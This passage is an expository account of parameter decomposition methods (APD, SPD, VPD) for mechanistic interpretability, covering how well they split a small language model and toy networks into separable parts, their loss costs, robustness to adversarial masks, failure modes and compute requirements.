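VPD's 205 is small compared with the number of pieces in use without any real decomposition. None of the 24 matrices has a rank above 768, so 24 × 768 = 18,432 rank-one pieces, all in use all the time, would reproduce the network exactly. VPD uses about a ninetieth of that, or eight or nine pieces per matrix. The 2.1% is a less reliable guide, because a method could lower it just by splitting its parts more finely. That doesn't seem to have happened here, since giving VPD more subcomponents left the number in use about the same.

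Subcomponents vary widely around these averages. An attention layer computes a query for the current position and a key for each position it can attend to, then takes information mainly from positions whose keys match the query. In layer 1, one subcomponent of the query matrix is important at 96.7% of positions and one subcomponent of the key matrix at 99.8%. Together they direct attention to the tokens just before the current one. Removing this query subcomponent sharply reduced attention to recent tokens. Removing any of the layer's other query subcomponents made no visible difference.

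This pair works across several of the layer's six attention heads, the parallel units that researchers have usually treated as the natural parts of an attention layer. So the part VPD found does not follow the obvious divisions in the network's design, much as the two memories in the eight-unit module did not follow its two blocks.

Other subcomponents are far more selective. One key subcomponent is important at 16% of positions, mostly punctuation, brackets, line breaks and common linking words. One query subcomponent responds to most forms of "to be" and similar verbs, but it usually matters only if "it", "there" or "here" came earlier, as in "there is". It works with two key subcomponents, one for "it" and one mainly for "there", though both help to pick out phrases like "it is". The "it" subcomponent sometimes links a verb to an unrelated "it" in a previous sentence.

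Descriptions like these can make a method look better than it is, since people are good at seeing patterns. As a check, the researchers showed a language model several passages on which a subcomponent was important and one on which it wasn't, and asked for the odd one out. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well in this test as the units of ordinary transcoders. A transcoder is a wider substitute for an MLP, trained to imitate it with only a few units active at a time.

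### What it costs in accuracy

The researchers measured accuracy by the loss, the average of $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. The original model's loss of 2.71 is the same as if it had to choose each time among $e^{2.71}\approx 15$ equally likely tokens. The table gives the loss for different ways of masking the subcomponents, always without the remainder.

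| Version of the model | Loss | Equally likely tokens | Pretraining compute recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 | 15.0 | 100% |
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 15.2 | 82.4% |
| Random masks | 2.84 | 17.1 | 26.9% |
| Only importances above 0, at full strength | 2.94 | 18.9 | 11.8% |
| Only importances above 0.1, at full strength | 2.95 | 19.1 | 11.3% |
| Causal importances as masks | 2.99 | 19.9 | 9.4% |
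| Only importances above 0.5, at full strength | 3.02 | 20.5 | 8.0% |

The last column compares each version with the original model at an earlier stage of training. With causal importances as masks, for example, the loss is 2.99, which the original model had already reached after 9.4% of its training compute, or roughly 9,400 of its 100,000 training steps. By this measure, the decomposed version loses all the improvement the original model made in the remaining 90% of its training.

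This is consistent with a rise in loss from only 2.71 to 2.99, because a model's loss falls fast at the start of training and very slowly towards the end, so a small difference near the end corresponds to a great deal of compute. Even the rise of 0.01 from leaving out the remainder lowers the recovery by 17.6 percentage points. Bushnaq and colleagues know of only one comparable figure for another method. Researchers recovered 10% when they replaced a single layer of GPT-4 with a sparse autoencoder, which describes activations as combinations of a few features from a very large set. VPD recovered between 8% and 27% with all four layers decomposed, but Bushnaq and colleagues warn that the comparison assumes both models used their training compute about equally efficiently.

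Neither figure shows which abilities the reduced model lost. It might be slightly worse at everything, or it might have lost some rare facts completely and kept the rest. Those outcomes would have very different implications for a claim about how networks store individual items.

The loss rises as the supposedly unneeded subcomponents are removed. It is 0.01 above the original model's with all of them in, 0.13 above it when random masks take away about half their strength, and 0.23 above it when they are gone. If they did nothing, these rows would all have the same loss, because each keeps all the important subcomponents at full strength. This looks like the effect of many parts that each contribute a little, although the figures alone can't rule out a few badly misjudged ones.

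A good score can also be misleading, as the comparison with transcoders showed. When the researchers replaced only the four MLPs, VPD raised the loss less than transcoders with their usual training did, for the same number of active parts. But VPD is trained on the model's final output, and when the researchers trained the transcoders that way too, the best ones beat VPD. One set raised the loss by 0.18, compared with about 0.32 to 0.42 for VPD.

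Those transcoders were trained on clean input from the original model. When they instead received input containing the errors of transcoders in earlier layers, the loss rose by 2.9 to 3.5, while the increase for VPD stayed in the same range as before. A substitute can imitate a network very well under one set of conditions without sharing its internal organisation. VPD is less able to do this because its parts are pieces of the network's own weights.

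### Where the decomposition breaks

The researchers also ran adversarial ablation on a batch of 128 texts, with increasing numbers of optimisation steps. The table gives the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original output and the output after the attack.

| Attack | Divergence from the original |
|---|---|
| 20 steps | 0.83 |
| 40 steps | 1.35 |
| 80 steps | 3.84 |
| 160 steps | 25.3 |
| 320 steps | 40.2 |
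| All 24 weight matrices set to zero | 67.2 |

The last row comes from a footnote in which Bushnaq and colleagues give a sense of the scale. It makes the attacks look milder than they are, since 40.2 seems to leave the model a good way from ruin. A better reference point is a model that gives every token in the vocabulary the same probability. Its divergence would be about $\ln 50{,}277 - 2.7 \approx 8$, if we assume that the original model's uncertainty about the next token roughly matches its loss. By that standard the model is useless somewhere between 80 and 160 steps, and after that it is confidently wrong. (Zeroing the matrices probably scores so badly for the same reason. It leaves the embedding connected directly to the output, and the likely result is a confident prediction that the current token will come again.)

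After 20 steps, however, the model's text is still not complete nonsense. The paper describes the decomposition as "somewhat robust" at 20 steps and "clearly not at all robust" at 160. The researchers had hoped for more robustness, and they suspect that a better adversary during training would achieve it.

Repeated runs also gave a mixed result. The researchers trained VPD five times from different random starts. They matched each direction that a subcomponent reads from or writes to in one run with the most similar direction in another, scoring similarity from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The average was 0.52 for reading and 0.48 for writing, compared with 0.13 for both before training. Whole subcomponents averaged only 0.28, but much of that drop occurs because the similarity of two rank-one matrices is the product of the similarities of their two directions. Transcoders with their usual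 training were more consistent across runs, at 0.81 for one type and 0.61 for another, while transcoders trained on the final output were slightly less consistent than VPD.

The runs found related but clearly different parts. Bushnaq and colleagues are unsure how much weight to give this. They think it quite possible that a network has a range of equally good decompositions and no single correct one. In that case it could have separable parts without there being a fact about which division into parts was correct.

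### "The princess lost her crown"

All these figures are averages over many texts. The paper also analyzes a few individual predictions, where it is easier to see how much a neat explanation leaves out.

After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. To find out what this prediction depends on, the researchers held the subcomponents fixed and trained new causal importances for that prediction alone, again with a penalty for every subcomponent kept. When they required only that "her" stay likely with the causal importances themselves used as masks, six subcomponents were enough.

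Four of the six subcomponents form a path from "princess". Two in the MLP of layer 0 respond to the word, and two in the attention part of layer 3 carry the information that the princess is female to the position of "lost". The remaining two, in the MLP of layer 2, respond to "lost" and make a pronoun more likely. With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" is 0.895. Restoring the others at random strengths raises it to 0.969. The same six also predict "her" after "The lady lost".

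However, a probability of 0.895 is somewhat suspicious, because the complete model only reaches 0.586, and an explanation of the model's prediction shouldn't predict better than the model does. When the researchers ran an adversary for just four steps, the probability of "her" fell below 0.0005.

Their explanation is that the six subcomponents are enough to promote "her" but can't suppress the other parts of the network that promote other words. Deleting everything else removes both those parts and whatever normally suppresses them, but an adversary can restore those parts alone. The lookup table for the two-by-two matrix had the same fault, since two of its pieces seemed to have no effect only because they cancelled each other out. Pruning with random masks kept 14 subcomponents, and an adversary still brought "her" below 0.0005.

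The researchers then required the prediction of "her" to hold under both random and adversarial masks, and this time the pruning kept 150 subcomponents. The probability of "her" was 1.000 with the importances as masks and 0.999 with random masks, but it still fell to 0.443 with adversarial masks, below the original 0.586. So even 150 subcomponents leave out something that matters. In their announcement of the paper, Bushnaq and colleagues say this casts some doubt on most of the small subnetworks that other methods have identified, because those methods generally don't use an adversary.

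The short explanation is still partly right. One of its six subcomponents, in layer 3, writes the female signal at "lost", and removing only that subcomponent from the full model changes the top prediction from "her" to "his". For "The prince lost", the model predicts "his" with a probability of 0.512. Pruning against an adversary kept 160 subcomponents for this sentence, and an attack lowered the probability to 0.383. Of the 150 subcomponents kept for the princess, 95 also appear at the same positions for the prince, but the ones that carry the female signal do not. Pruning without an adversary again gave six subcomponents for the prince, and those six produce "his" even when the sentence is about a princess. This suggests that "his" is the default and "her" needs an extra signal.

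One of the subcomponents that carry that signal from "princess" is important for female names and for passages about women, but also in a range of other contexts, perhaps especially scientific ones.

The researchers found the same gap when they studied closing brackets. After "< u , v", the model gives ">" a probability of 0.547. Without an adversary, 14 subcomponents seem to account for this, compared with 158 with one. The case also tests directly which kind of mask to trust. Removing the important output subcomponents of layer 1's attention at the position of "v" from the complete model lowers the probability of ">" to 0.015. Removing them from the pruned network lowers it to 0.021 under adversarial masks, close to the complete model's result. With the importances as masks, the probability stays at about 1.000, which would wrongly suggest that these subcomponents play no part in the prediction.

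### Two ways to read the numbers

An advocate of separate parts would probably begin with the comparison between 205 and 18,432. An ordinary trained network didn't have to have a description that short, and it's hard to see how one could exist if all the weights worked together on everything. Removing 99% of the potential pieces at each position raises the model's uncertainty only from about that of a choice among 15 tokens to that of a choice among 20. Many of the parts also have jobs that a person can state and test. For example, removing one subcomponent turns "her" into "his", and the researchers could change how the model completes emoticons by rewriting another by hand. Goodfire argues that if simple parts add up to the network, matter as rarely as possible and still reproduce its behaviour, then they are real structure in it.

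A defender of holistic storage could accept most of these measurements and still object to the word "reproduce". The decomposed model has lost the benefit of nine-tenths of its training. One pronoun in a five-word sentence needs 150 parts, and even those don't hold up under attack. Some combinations of supposedly idle parts are essential, as one would expect if the knowledge ran through the whole network and the decomposition had picked out only its most prominent strands. On this view, the overlapping jobs and the disagreements between runs are signs that the decomposition imposed divisions the network doesn't have.

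The two sides disagree mainly about what causes the gap between the decomposition and the network. One side will attribute it to an imperfect search that a better method would improve on, and the other to the network itself. Both explanations predict some loss of accuracy and some fragility, but neither predicts how much.

The parts in these examples perform functions involving recent tokens, brackets, verbs and gender. None of them corresponds to a single proposition like "Dogs have fur", the kind of item Ramsey and colleagues had in mind. The results therefore count against the no-parts reading mostly as a claim about functions. A defender could concede this and still maintain that individual facts have no parts of their own. This disagreement doesn't affect the shared-weight reading.

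This decomposition partly succeeded, so later failures can be compared with it. If VPD could keep a similar model's loss near 2.84 under random masks only by using several thousand subcomponents at each position, that would be a far worse result. A decomposition that used about 205 but made the model useless after 20 adversarial steps would also be far worse. A divergence of 25 after 160 steps would not show that a network is unusual, because the best decomposition of a language model so far has the same weakness.

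## When the search fails although the parts exist

The search could cause the gap between VPD's decomposition and the language model in two ways. Training might not reach the best solution to the problem the researchers set. Or it might reach that solution and still miss the network's real parts, because the penalties don't measure quite what the researchers wanted. Longer training or better settings may help with the first problem but won't help with the second.

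Researchers have run into both faults, mostly in toy networks small enough for them to know the right answer in advance.

### Toy networks with known parts

Braun and colleagues tested APD on three kinds of toy network. In the SPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues reused all three and added two harder ones.

The simplest comes from the work of Elhage and colleagues on feature superposition. It squeezes a list of features into fewer dimensions and then tries to restore the list:

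$$\hat{x}=\mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W x+b)$$

ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. With five features and two dimensions, $W$ has two rows and five columns. Each input contains only a few features, and a column of $W$ matters only when its feature is present. The right decomposition therefore has five parts, each containing one column of $W$ and zeros elsewhere. Singular value decomposition, a standard way of splitting a matrix, would find at most two parts, since $W$ has rank two.

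The table compares the two methods. "Direction" is the average similarity between each true column and its best-matching part, and "size" is the ratio of their lengths. Both would be 1 in a perfect decomposition.

| Toy network | Known parts | APD | SPD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 features in 2 dimensions | 5 | direction 0.998, size 0.893 | direction 1.000, size 0.993 |
| 40 features in 10 dimensions | 40 | direction 0.996, size 0.935 | direction 1.000, size 1.010 |
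| Both of these with an identity matrix in the middle | 5 + 2 and 40 + 10 | failed | found |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons in one layer | 100 in the input matrix | found, some mixed with a second function | found |
| 100 functions on 50 neurons in two layers | 100 across the input matrices | found, with more mixing | found, slightly too large |
| 102 functions on 51 neurons in three layers | 102 across the input matrices | struggled beyond two layers | found |

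The identity matrix tests whether a method invents parts. It passes its input on unchanged, so almost every input needs all of it, and a method that split it into one piece per feature would be inventing structure. SPD had 20 subcomponents available for the smaller network's identity matrix and used two, the minimum for a matrix of rank two.

In the last three networks, each function takes one input $x$ and returns $x+\mathrm{ReLU}(x)$. There are about twice as many functions as neurons, so the functions have to share neurons. To test whether APD's parts were separate, Braun and colleagues removed half of them at random, sparing those responsible for the current input. The output usually changed very little, but sometimes the error was much larger because a few of the removed parts also helped compute a second function.

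These are good results for SPD, but the function networks' parts were only partly known in advance. Bushnaq and colleagues had expected one part per function in the matrix that feeds the neurons, but were unsure what to expect in the matrix that carries the neurons' output onwards. APD had split that second matrix into about 100 parts, one per function. SPD found 50 subcomponents that were always in use together, which makes them a single part of rank 50. Bushnaq and colleagues think SPD is right and that APD went wrong because of a badly chosen setting.

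Simple geometry supports their view. The input matrix reads from a space of 1,000 dimensions, where 100 signals can stay almost entirely separate. The output matrix reads from 50 neurons, which allow only 50 mutually perpendicular directions. A part that reads the neurons' pattern for one function will therefore also pick up something when certain other functions are running, and removing it will disturb them. The network has a separate part for each function in the input matrix but only a shared part in the output matrix, so a decomposition that yields no separate parts in the output matrix has not failed.

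### Searches that went wrong

These results were hard to get with APD. When Apollo Research, the AI safety organisation where the method's authors worked, announced it, they warned that its optimisation could be "painfully brittle". For the network with five features in two dimensions, the authors had to change how they estimated each part's importance, and the change didn't help in other networks. In the one-layer function network, many parts "died" during training (no input activated them any more), so the authors supplied 130 parts to give 100 a better chance of surviving.

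Much of the trouble came from $k$, the number of parts APD used when it ran the network on each batch of inputs. APD selected the $k$ parts with the highest estimated importance. If $k$ was larger than the number of functions in use, APD spread one function over several parts. Only the selected parts received corrections from the output, so a part that APD had wrongly left out had little chance to recover. The importance estimates were also rough, and a systematic error in them could lead APD to train the wrong part for a function.

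The parts also came out too small, by about 11% in the smallest network. APD encouraged simplicity with a penalty that fell when a part's weights shrank. But the parts still had to add up to the original weights, so other parts made up the difference, which mixed pieces of other mechanisms into them. Imperfect optimisation doesn't fully explain this, since a perfect optimiser would have made the same compromise between the penalties.

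SPD removed $k$, the rough estimates and the size penalty. Its learned importances let even an unneeded subcomponent receive corrections on nearly every input. The toy networks that had needed so much tuning with APD were now fairly easy to decompose, and the shrinkage in the first two almost disappeared. It would have been a mistake to conclude from APD's failure on the identity-matrix networks that they had no separate parts, because SPD found those parts five months later.

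SPD also failed when Bushnaq and colleagues set the penalty on importances too high. It broke the rank-50 part of the one-layer function network into roughly 100 pieces, about one per function. This looked like the false splitting that parameter decomposition was supposed to avoid, although the importances also fell far below 1 and the output became inaccurate.

In the VPD paper, Bushnaq and colleagues traced most of this splitting to a mathematical error. A function that keeps causal importances from going negative by returning zero for all negative inputs gives training no signal for bringing a subcomponent back once its importance has reached zero. SPD therefore used a function with a slight slope below zero, which allowed the importances to become slightly negative. With $g=-0.05$ and $r=0$, the mask formula gives

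$$m=g+(1-g)\,r=-0.05$$

A mask of −0.05 adds a small reversed copy of a subcomponent instead of removing it, as a mask of 0 would. The authors found that negative masks made training unstable. VPD sets the importance to exactly zero and uses the slope only to calculate corrections, and the splitting largely disappears.

This correction took almost a year to appear in print, and it concerned networks with about 100 parts. Such an error could affect every run on every network, so researchers could easily mistake it for a fact about neural networks.

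VPD still needs careful tuning. According to the VPD paper, the penalty on importances, the learning rate and the adversary's learning rate usually need the most work on a new model. Too strong a penalty on importances can make the output inaccurate, and too weak a penalty can leave the active count high, even in a network that decomposes well at some setting in between.

### When the wrong parts get the best score

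Even perfect optimisation wouldn't have found the circuits in a toy network that Bushnaq and colleagues discuss in the VPD paper. The network uses ping-pong superposition, in which layers of 21 neurons hold 64 circuits. Each circuit is a rank-one matrix, and only one is active at a time. The circuits come in groups of eight that share exactly the same origin neurons or target neurons.

Suppose the eight circuits in a group all write in the direction $u$ and read from eight different directions, $v_1$ to $v_8$. Their sum is

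$$u v_1^\top+u v_2^\top+\dots+u v_8^\top=u\,(v_1+v_2+\dots+v_8)^\top$$

This is also a rank-one matrix, so a single subcomponent can hold all eight circuits. The same is true if the circuits share a reading direction instead. The whole network then needs eight subcomponents, although it has 64 circuits.

The minimality penalty is the same for these two decompositions, because only one circuit is active at a time and each input needs one subcomponent either way. Removal tests don't distinguish them either, since in both cases the output is correct and the idle subcomponents contribute nothing.

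A decomposition into eight subcomponents would therefore have a low active count, an accurate output, no remainder and excellent robustness, even though the network has 64 parts that can be removed one at a time. Each subcomponent would do eight unrelated jobs, so someone who inspected them might well conclude, wrongly, that the network stores its circuits inseparably.

VPD's frequency penalty is meant to break this tie. If each circuit is used at 10 positions in a batch, the frequency penalties, up to a scaling factor, are

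$$64\times 10\log_2(1+10)\approx 2{,}214$$

for 64 separate subcomponents and

$$8\times 80\log_2(1+80)\approx 4{,}058$$

for eight combined ones. The separate circuits now win clearly. Combining eight circuits adds nearly $\log_2 8=3$ to the cost of every use.

The logarithm was chosen largely by trial and error, but the paper also gives an argument for it based on description length. Writing down a subcomponent requires rounding its numbers, and the rounding causes errors wherever the subcomponent is used. Using it twice as often doubles the total error, so keeping that total constant requires more digits. The number of extra digits grows with the logarithm of the number of uses.

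Something like ping-pong superposition also happened in practice. Some decompositions contained subcomponents that seemed to do two unrelated jobs, one when the activations pointed strongly along the reading direction and the other when they pointed strongly the opposite way. The authors added the frequency penalty partly for this reason, and they report that setting it too low tends to produce fewer subcomponents that each do more jobs. They are not confident that this penalty is the best choice, and subcomponents may combine mechanisms in other ways that nobody has noticed yet.

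In the language model, one of the subcomponents that carry the female signal from "princess" is also important in some scientific contexts. This could mean that the network stores the two functions together, or that the penalty was too weak to separate them.

### An adversary that is too strict

The adversary can make the opposite mistake and reject a correct decomposition, as with the 1,000 idle mechanisms whose tiny effects cancelled out. The problem gets worse the more circuits a network holds.

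Suppose there are $N$ idle circuits, and each changes the output by $+\epsilon$ or $-\epsilon$ at random. With all of them in place, their total effect is typically around $\epsilon\sqrt{N}$. An adversary that removes every circuit with a negative effect leaves a total of about $\epsilon N/2$, which is larger by a factor of

$$\frac{\epsilon N/2}{\epsilon\sqrt{N}}=\frac{\sqrt{N}}{2}$$

The adversary makes the noise five times as large with 100 idle circuits, and fifty times as large with 10,000. So a network with more circuits can look much more fragile under attack even though each circuit is just as separate. Random masks would hardly show this, because they remove positive and negative effects in roughly equal numbers.

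Theoretical models of circuits in superposition all have some noise of this kind, because circuits that share neurons interfere with each other slightly. If a part counted as separate only when removing it left the output exactly unchanged, these models would have no separate parts, even though their designers put the parts in by hand, and the no-parts reading would be true only because the definition was so strict.

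At evaluation, Bushnaq and colleagues make the adversary use one set of removals for a whole batch of texts, which limits its ability to exploit noise. Training uses a version that needs less compute, in which the adversary keeps a set of removals from one batch to the next and adjusts it only three times per batch. Because the texts keep changing, it can't tailor its attack closely to them. But it may get stuck on a poor attack, which would make its penalty useless.

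They suggest deciding how much robustness to demand by asking which removals someone might realistically make, and on which texts. A decomposition is good enough if it is unlikely to fail under those removals. They concede that the idle circuits "really are *somewhat* involved" in the output, though this shows up only in extremely rare combinations. A description that leaves these circuits out is much shorter and nearly always predicts correctly.

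That answer is sensible for an engineer who wants to edit a model. It is awkward for the dispute about holistic storage, because whether a part counts as separate then depends on a tolerance that somebody has to choose. The fair way is to fix the tolerance before running the decomposition, preferably by measuring how much noise an adversary can exploit in a network whose parts are known.

### Correct pieces, wrongly grouped

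Even if every subcomponent is right, the step that groups them into components can go wrong. The clustering method in the VPD paper starts with each subcomponent on its own and merges pairs to reduce the total cost

$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}s_i\big(\log_2 k+\alpha\,r_i\big)$$

where $k$ is the number of groups, $s_i$ is how often group $i$ is in use, and $r_i$ is its rank. The first term is the cost of saying which group is in use, and the second is the cost of describing what it contains. Merging two subcomponents that always work together saves having to name both. Merging two that don't means that every use of one brings in the other unnecessarily.

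Researchers choose the number $\alpha$, which sets the balance. Suppose there are 10,000 groups, all of rank one, and two of them are used equally often. If half the uses of each group coincide with uses of the other, the method merges them only when $\alpha$ is below about 6.6. If 90% coincide, the limit rises to about 60. Bushnaq and colleagues did not tune $\alpha$ carefully.

The clustering method also groups subcomponents only if they are in use at the same position in a text, but some mechanisms work across positions. An induction head, for example, finds an earlier occurrence of the current word and predicts that the word that followed it will come next. Its key subcomponents work at the earlier position and its query subcomponents at the current one. The method could therefore list the two halves of this mechanism as unrelated.

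Grouping after the search can also make the adversary too strict. Suppose a true part consists of two subcomponents whose effects cancel on some input. Removing both, or reducing them by the same fraction, changes nothing on that input. But VPD's adversary can remove one and leave the other, so VPD has to mark both as important, which inflates the count of active subcomponents. The authors don't know whether this is a serious problem in practice.

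In *Functioning coactivation, not Fisher, recovers published residual-MLP mechanisms*, Mayner compared ten ways of measuring which subcomponents belong together. The tests used 20 SPD and VPD decompositions of toy networks with known mechanisms. Grouping subcomponents by how often they were important at the same time scored 0.99, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is chance. Grouping them by the similarity of their effects on the output scored −0.01.

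The ranking reversed on a different benchmark of 27 artificial decompositions, in which Mayner had planted the correct groups. Joint use scored about 0, and the rival scored 0.36. Mayner treats this benchmark as a check on the measures, not as a general argument for the rival. But it shows that a grouping method can be nearly perfect on one set of known mechanisms and useless on another.

Nobody knows the correct groups in the 67-million-parameter language model, so Mayner tested whether a few groups could reproduce particular predictions. Grouping subcomponents by joint use worked better than the alternatives. For the prompt "After lunch, the businesswoman returned to", the groups selected by joint use restored 99.9% of the support for "her" that was lost when everything was switched off. Groups from two other measures restored almost none. All three measures started from the same subcomponents,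 so someone who had tried only the unsuccessful ones could easily have attributed the failure to the network.

### How to test for a failed search

If VPD fails on a network, the easiest way to check whether the search was to blame is to run it again from several random starts. If one run in ten finds a good decomposition, the parts exist and the other nine runs missed them.

If all ten runs fail, the result is harder to interpret. If they stopped at different losses, that suggests poor optimisation, since at least some of them could have done better. If they reached the same loss with the same poor parts, bad luck is unlikely, but the runs may still share a fault, such as SPD's negative masks. If they reached the same loss with different parts, the penalties may not favour any one of several solutions.

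Runs can disagree even when a network has parts, so disagreement alone is not evidence that it lacks them. SPD's results on the two- and three-layer function networks depended on the random start, although a correct decomposition existed. On the language model, the similarity between whole subcomponents from different runs was only 0.28, but it was 0.012 before training, so the runs were clearly responding to something in the network. Grouping the subcomponents raised the similarity only slightly, to 0.32.

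A more informative test is to plant known mechanisms in a network the size of the language model and run VPD with the same settings. The toy results don't show whether the search works at that size. The three-layer function network has 102 functions and about 102,000 weights in the matrices that SPD decomposed, while the language model has about 28 million weights and nearly 10,000 subcomponents in use.

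The more reliably VPD finds planted mechanisms, the stronger the evidence that its failure on the original network provides. If it misses them, we learn very little about the original network from that failure. Suppose the original network was initially judged equally likely to have separate parts or none, and that VPD always fails when there are none. If VPD succeeds on 95% of planted networks, its failure on the original raises the probability that there are no parts from 50% to about 95%. If it succeeds on only half of them, the probability rises to about 67%.

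Those figures are accurate only if planted mechanisms are as hard to find as natural ones, and planted ones are probably easier. Hand-built mechanisms tend to be tidy, while training may produce mechanisms that overlap, interfere and often occur together. A good planted network should therefore include shared neurons, groups like those in ping-pong superposition, and mechanisms that work across several positions.

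Researchers could also plant a known mechanism in the network that VPD failed to decompose, much as chemists add a known amount of a substance to a sample to check that their instrument can detect it there. The mechanism could be a small rank-one matrix that responds to an invented word and makes a particular next word likely. If VPD recovers this addition but still finds nothing else, the size of the network, the data and the settings can't be the whole explanation. But a single isolated mechanism is easy to find, so this would not show that VPD could find thousands of entangled ones.

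Planting has another advantage, which is that the researcher can write down the correct decomposition and calculate its loss. Comparing that with the loss VPD reached separates the two faults this section began with:

| Result | What it would show |
|---|---|
| The hand-built solution has a lower loss | The penalties favour the true parts, but training didn't reach them |
| VPD's solution has a lower loss | The penalties favour the wrong parts, so better optimisation won't help |
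| The losses are equal but the parts differ | The penalties can't distinguish the two, as in ping-pong superposition without the frequency penalty |

The hand-built solution also needs a causal importance for every subcomponent on every input. One can specify these from the design, or hold the parts fixed and train only the importance function. Another check is to start VPD from the correct decomposition. If training stays there, the difficulty is reaching it from a random start. If training moves away and the loss keeps falling, the problem is the penalties.

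A hand-built solution has to be compared with VPD's one penalty at a time. In the main language-model run, the final training loss was 24.62. About 24.0 of that came from the penalty on the remainder, because the researchers gave it a weight of ten million. The penalties for accuracy, robustness and minimality added up to only about 0.63. A hand-built solution with no remainder would therefore have a much lower total loss, even if its parts were much worse than VPD's.

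Nobody knows the correct decomposition of a natural network, so researchers can compare VPD's result only with the best solution found so far. If a later run does better on every penalty, the earlier run had not found the best solution. A better solution may still exist even if no later run finds one, especially if all the runs had the same limits on training time and number of subcomponents.

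## When compute or capacity runs out

Decomposition takes a lot of compute, so researchers have to limit how many subcomponents they provide and how long they train. If either limit is too low, the search can fail on a network that does have separate parts.

### What a decomposition costs

In APD, each part was a complete set of weights for the whole network, which scales badly. Bushnaq and colleagues decomposed about 28 million weights of the four-layer language model into 38,912 rank-one subcomponents. The same number of APD parts, each covering all 28 million weights, would take up 1.1 trillion numbers. A rank-one subcomponent consists of only two vectors, so one for a 768-by-768 matrix takes up 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824, and all 38,912 together take up about 121 million.

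That leaves the cost of computation. Each training step of VPD runs the original model, runs and updates the causal importance function, and runs the model with random masks. It also works on the adversary's masks three times. Each time takes a forward pass, which runs the masked network on the text, and a backward pass, which works out how small changes would affect the output. Vigouroux and Sharkey give simple rules for estimating the arithmetic in such a run. With the dimensions of the VPD run, their rules give roughly these figures:

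| Step | Billions of operations per token |
|---|---|
| Original model | 0.14 |
| Causal importance function | 3.33 |
| Random masks | 0.98 |
| Adversarial masks | 2.93 |
| Total | 7.38 |

By the same rules, training the original model took about 0.42 billion operations per token. The decomposition used a quarter as many tokens as training did (13 billion against 52 billion) but needed four to five times as much computation in total.

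The compute needed may also grow faster than the network. Bushnaq and colleagues expect larger models to need a larger importance function, and deeper ones may need more adversarial steps. The number of subcomponents matters even more. Linsefors and Bushnaq estimate that the maximum number of circuits in a layer grows with the square of its width. A layer ten times as wide has 100 times as many weights, but its decomposition could need 100 times as many subcomponents, each ten times as long, or 1,000 times as many numbers in total. Real networks may hold far fewer circuits than the maximum.

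### How to tell the two shortages apart

Capacity runs out when there are fewer subcomponents than mechanisms. The toy network with 100 functions on 50 neurons needs at least 100 subcomponents in its input matrix. If a researcher provided only 60, some functions would have no subcomponent, or some subcomponents would serve several functions. Every subcomponent would be in use, and adding more would improve the result.

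When a matrix has enough subcomponents, Bushnaq and colleagues typically see a sharp drop in average importance between those in use and the idle ones. Checking each matrix separately is worthwhile because one could run out while the others had plenty to spare. In layer 1 of the language model, none of the attention matrices was close to its limit. The query matrix used 15 of its 512 subcomponents, the key matrix 48 of 512, the value matrix 226 of 1,024 and the output matrix 97 of 1,024.

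Compute runs out when training stops before the decomposition has finished improving. There may be plenty of idle subcomponents, and a longer run gives a better result. Vigouroux and Sharkey found that a full decomposition of the toy network with 100 functions took about 2,500 training steps to settle. Someone who had stopped at 500 steps could have wrongly concluded that the decomposition had failed.

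The end of a single training curve does not reliably show whether a VPD run was long enough. The exponent $p$ in the minimality penalty falls over the planned length of the run, so the active count normally keeps falling until the end. Meanwhile, the learning rate drops to a tenth of its starting value, which can flatten the error curve even if more training would have helped. A fair comparison needs complete runs of different lengths, because a run stopped halfway is not equivalent to a complete run of half the length. Halfway through, $p$ is still 1.2, so the penalty on small importances is much weaker than it will be at the end.

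Short training probably does the most harm to the recovery of rare mechanisms. Each batch in the VPD run contained 32,768 text positions, so a mechanism needed at one position in a million came up in about one batch in 30, or about 13,000 times in the whole run. One needed at one position in a billion came up about 13 times. Facts about obscure people and places are probably among these rare cases, and they are also the closest thing in a language model to the propositions in Network A. An unfinished search could therefore find parts for grammar and brackets but none for individual facts, even if the facts had parts too.

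### The capacity sweep

To see whether more subcomponents would change the result, Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with half, twice and four times as many as in the main run. The total ranged from 19,456 to 155,648, but about 6,500 to 7,000 stayed in use every time, and the active count and accuracy hardly changed. By contrast, when the researchers trained transcoders with about 4,000 and 32,000 units, most of the units were in use at both sizes.

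The main run is one of the four in this comparison, and 9,972 of its subcomponents were in use by the earlier count. That count included every subcomponent with an average importance above one in a million, while the sweep counted those active at least once per million tokens. Taken literally, these definitions can't explain why the sweep's count is lower. Importance never exceeds 1, so any subcomponent that passes the first test should also pass the second. The sweep probably ignored very small importances, which the authors say are often meaningless. The comparison between sizes is still fair as long as the same rule applied to all four runs.

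If the main run had been short of subcomponents, the larger runs should have used the extra ones to reach a lower error or a lower active count. They reached neither, and even the smallest run left almost two-thirds of its subcomponents idle. This is good evidence that capacity did not limit this decomposition.

If the number of parts in use had grown, the result would have been harder to interpret. A larger transcoder can replace one general unit with several narrow ones and get a better score without finding anything new. VPD's removal tests discourage this splitting because the supposedly idle pieces would disturb the output whenever the masks left them partly switched on, which is also why the tests rule out a lookup table.

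The plateau does not rule out a shortage of compute, since adding subcomponents doesn't give the search more time to find rare mechanisms. It also doesn't show whether several mechanisms share a subcomponent, which the penalties allow in cases such as ping-pong superposition. Any mechanism needed less than once per million tokens would be missing from the count at every size.

### Cheaper searches

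Frontier language models can have trillions of parameters, tens of thousands of times as many as the 28 million weights that VPD decomposed. Several researchers have tried to decompose larger networks by making the search easier, but each approach involved a tradeoff.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) applied SPD to a two-layer attention-only network that had learned to find an earlier token and copy the one after it. SPD recovered the expected two-step mechanism, using one subcomponent in each of five matrices and 11 in the sixth. The sixth matrix needs more than one rank-one subcomponent because it has to carry the identity of any of 128 tokens.

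They then decomposed GPT-2 small, a 12-layer language model, using only two sentences: "Kobe Bryant plays the sport of basketball" and "Tiger Woods plays the sport of golf". SPD found 96 active subcomponents. Two in the first MLP were active only on parts of Bryant's name and one only on "Woods". Suppressing the directions of these three subcomponents in the original model made it much less likely to predict the correct sport and had little effect on other facts. The model could still name Tiger Woods when asked for the most famous athlete in golf.

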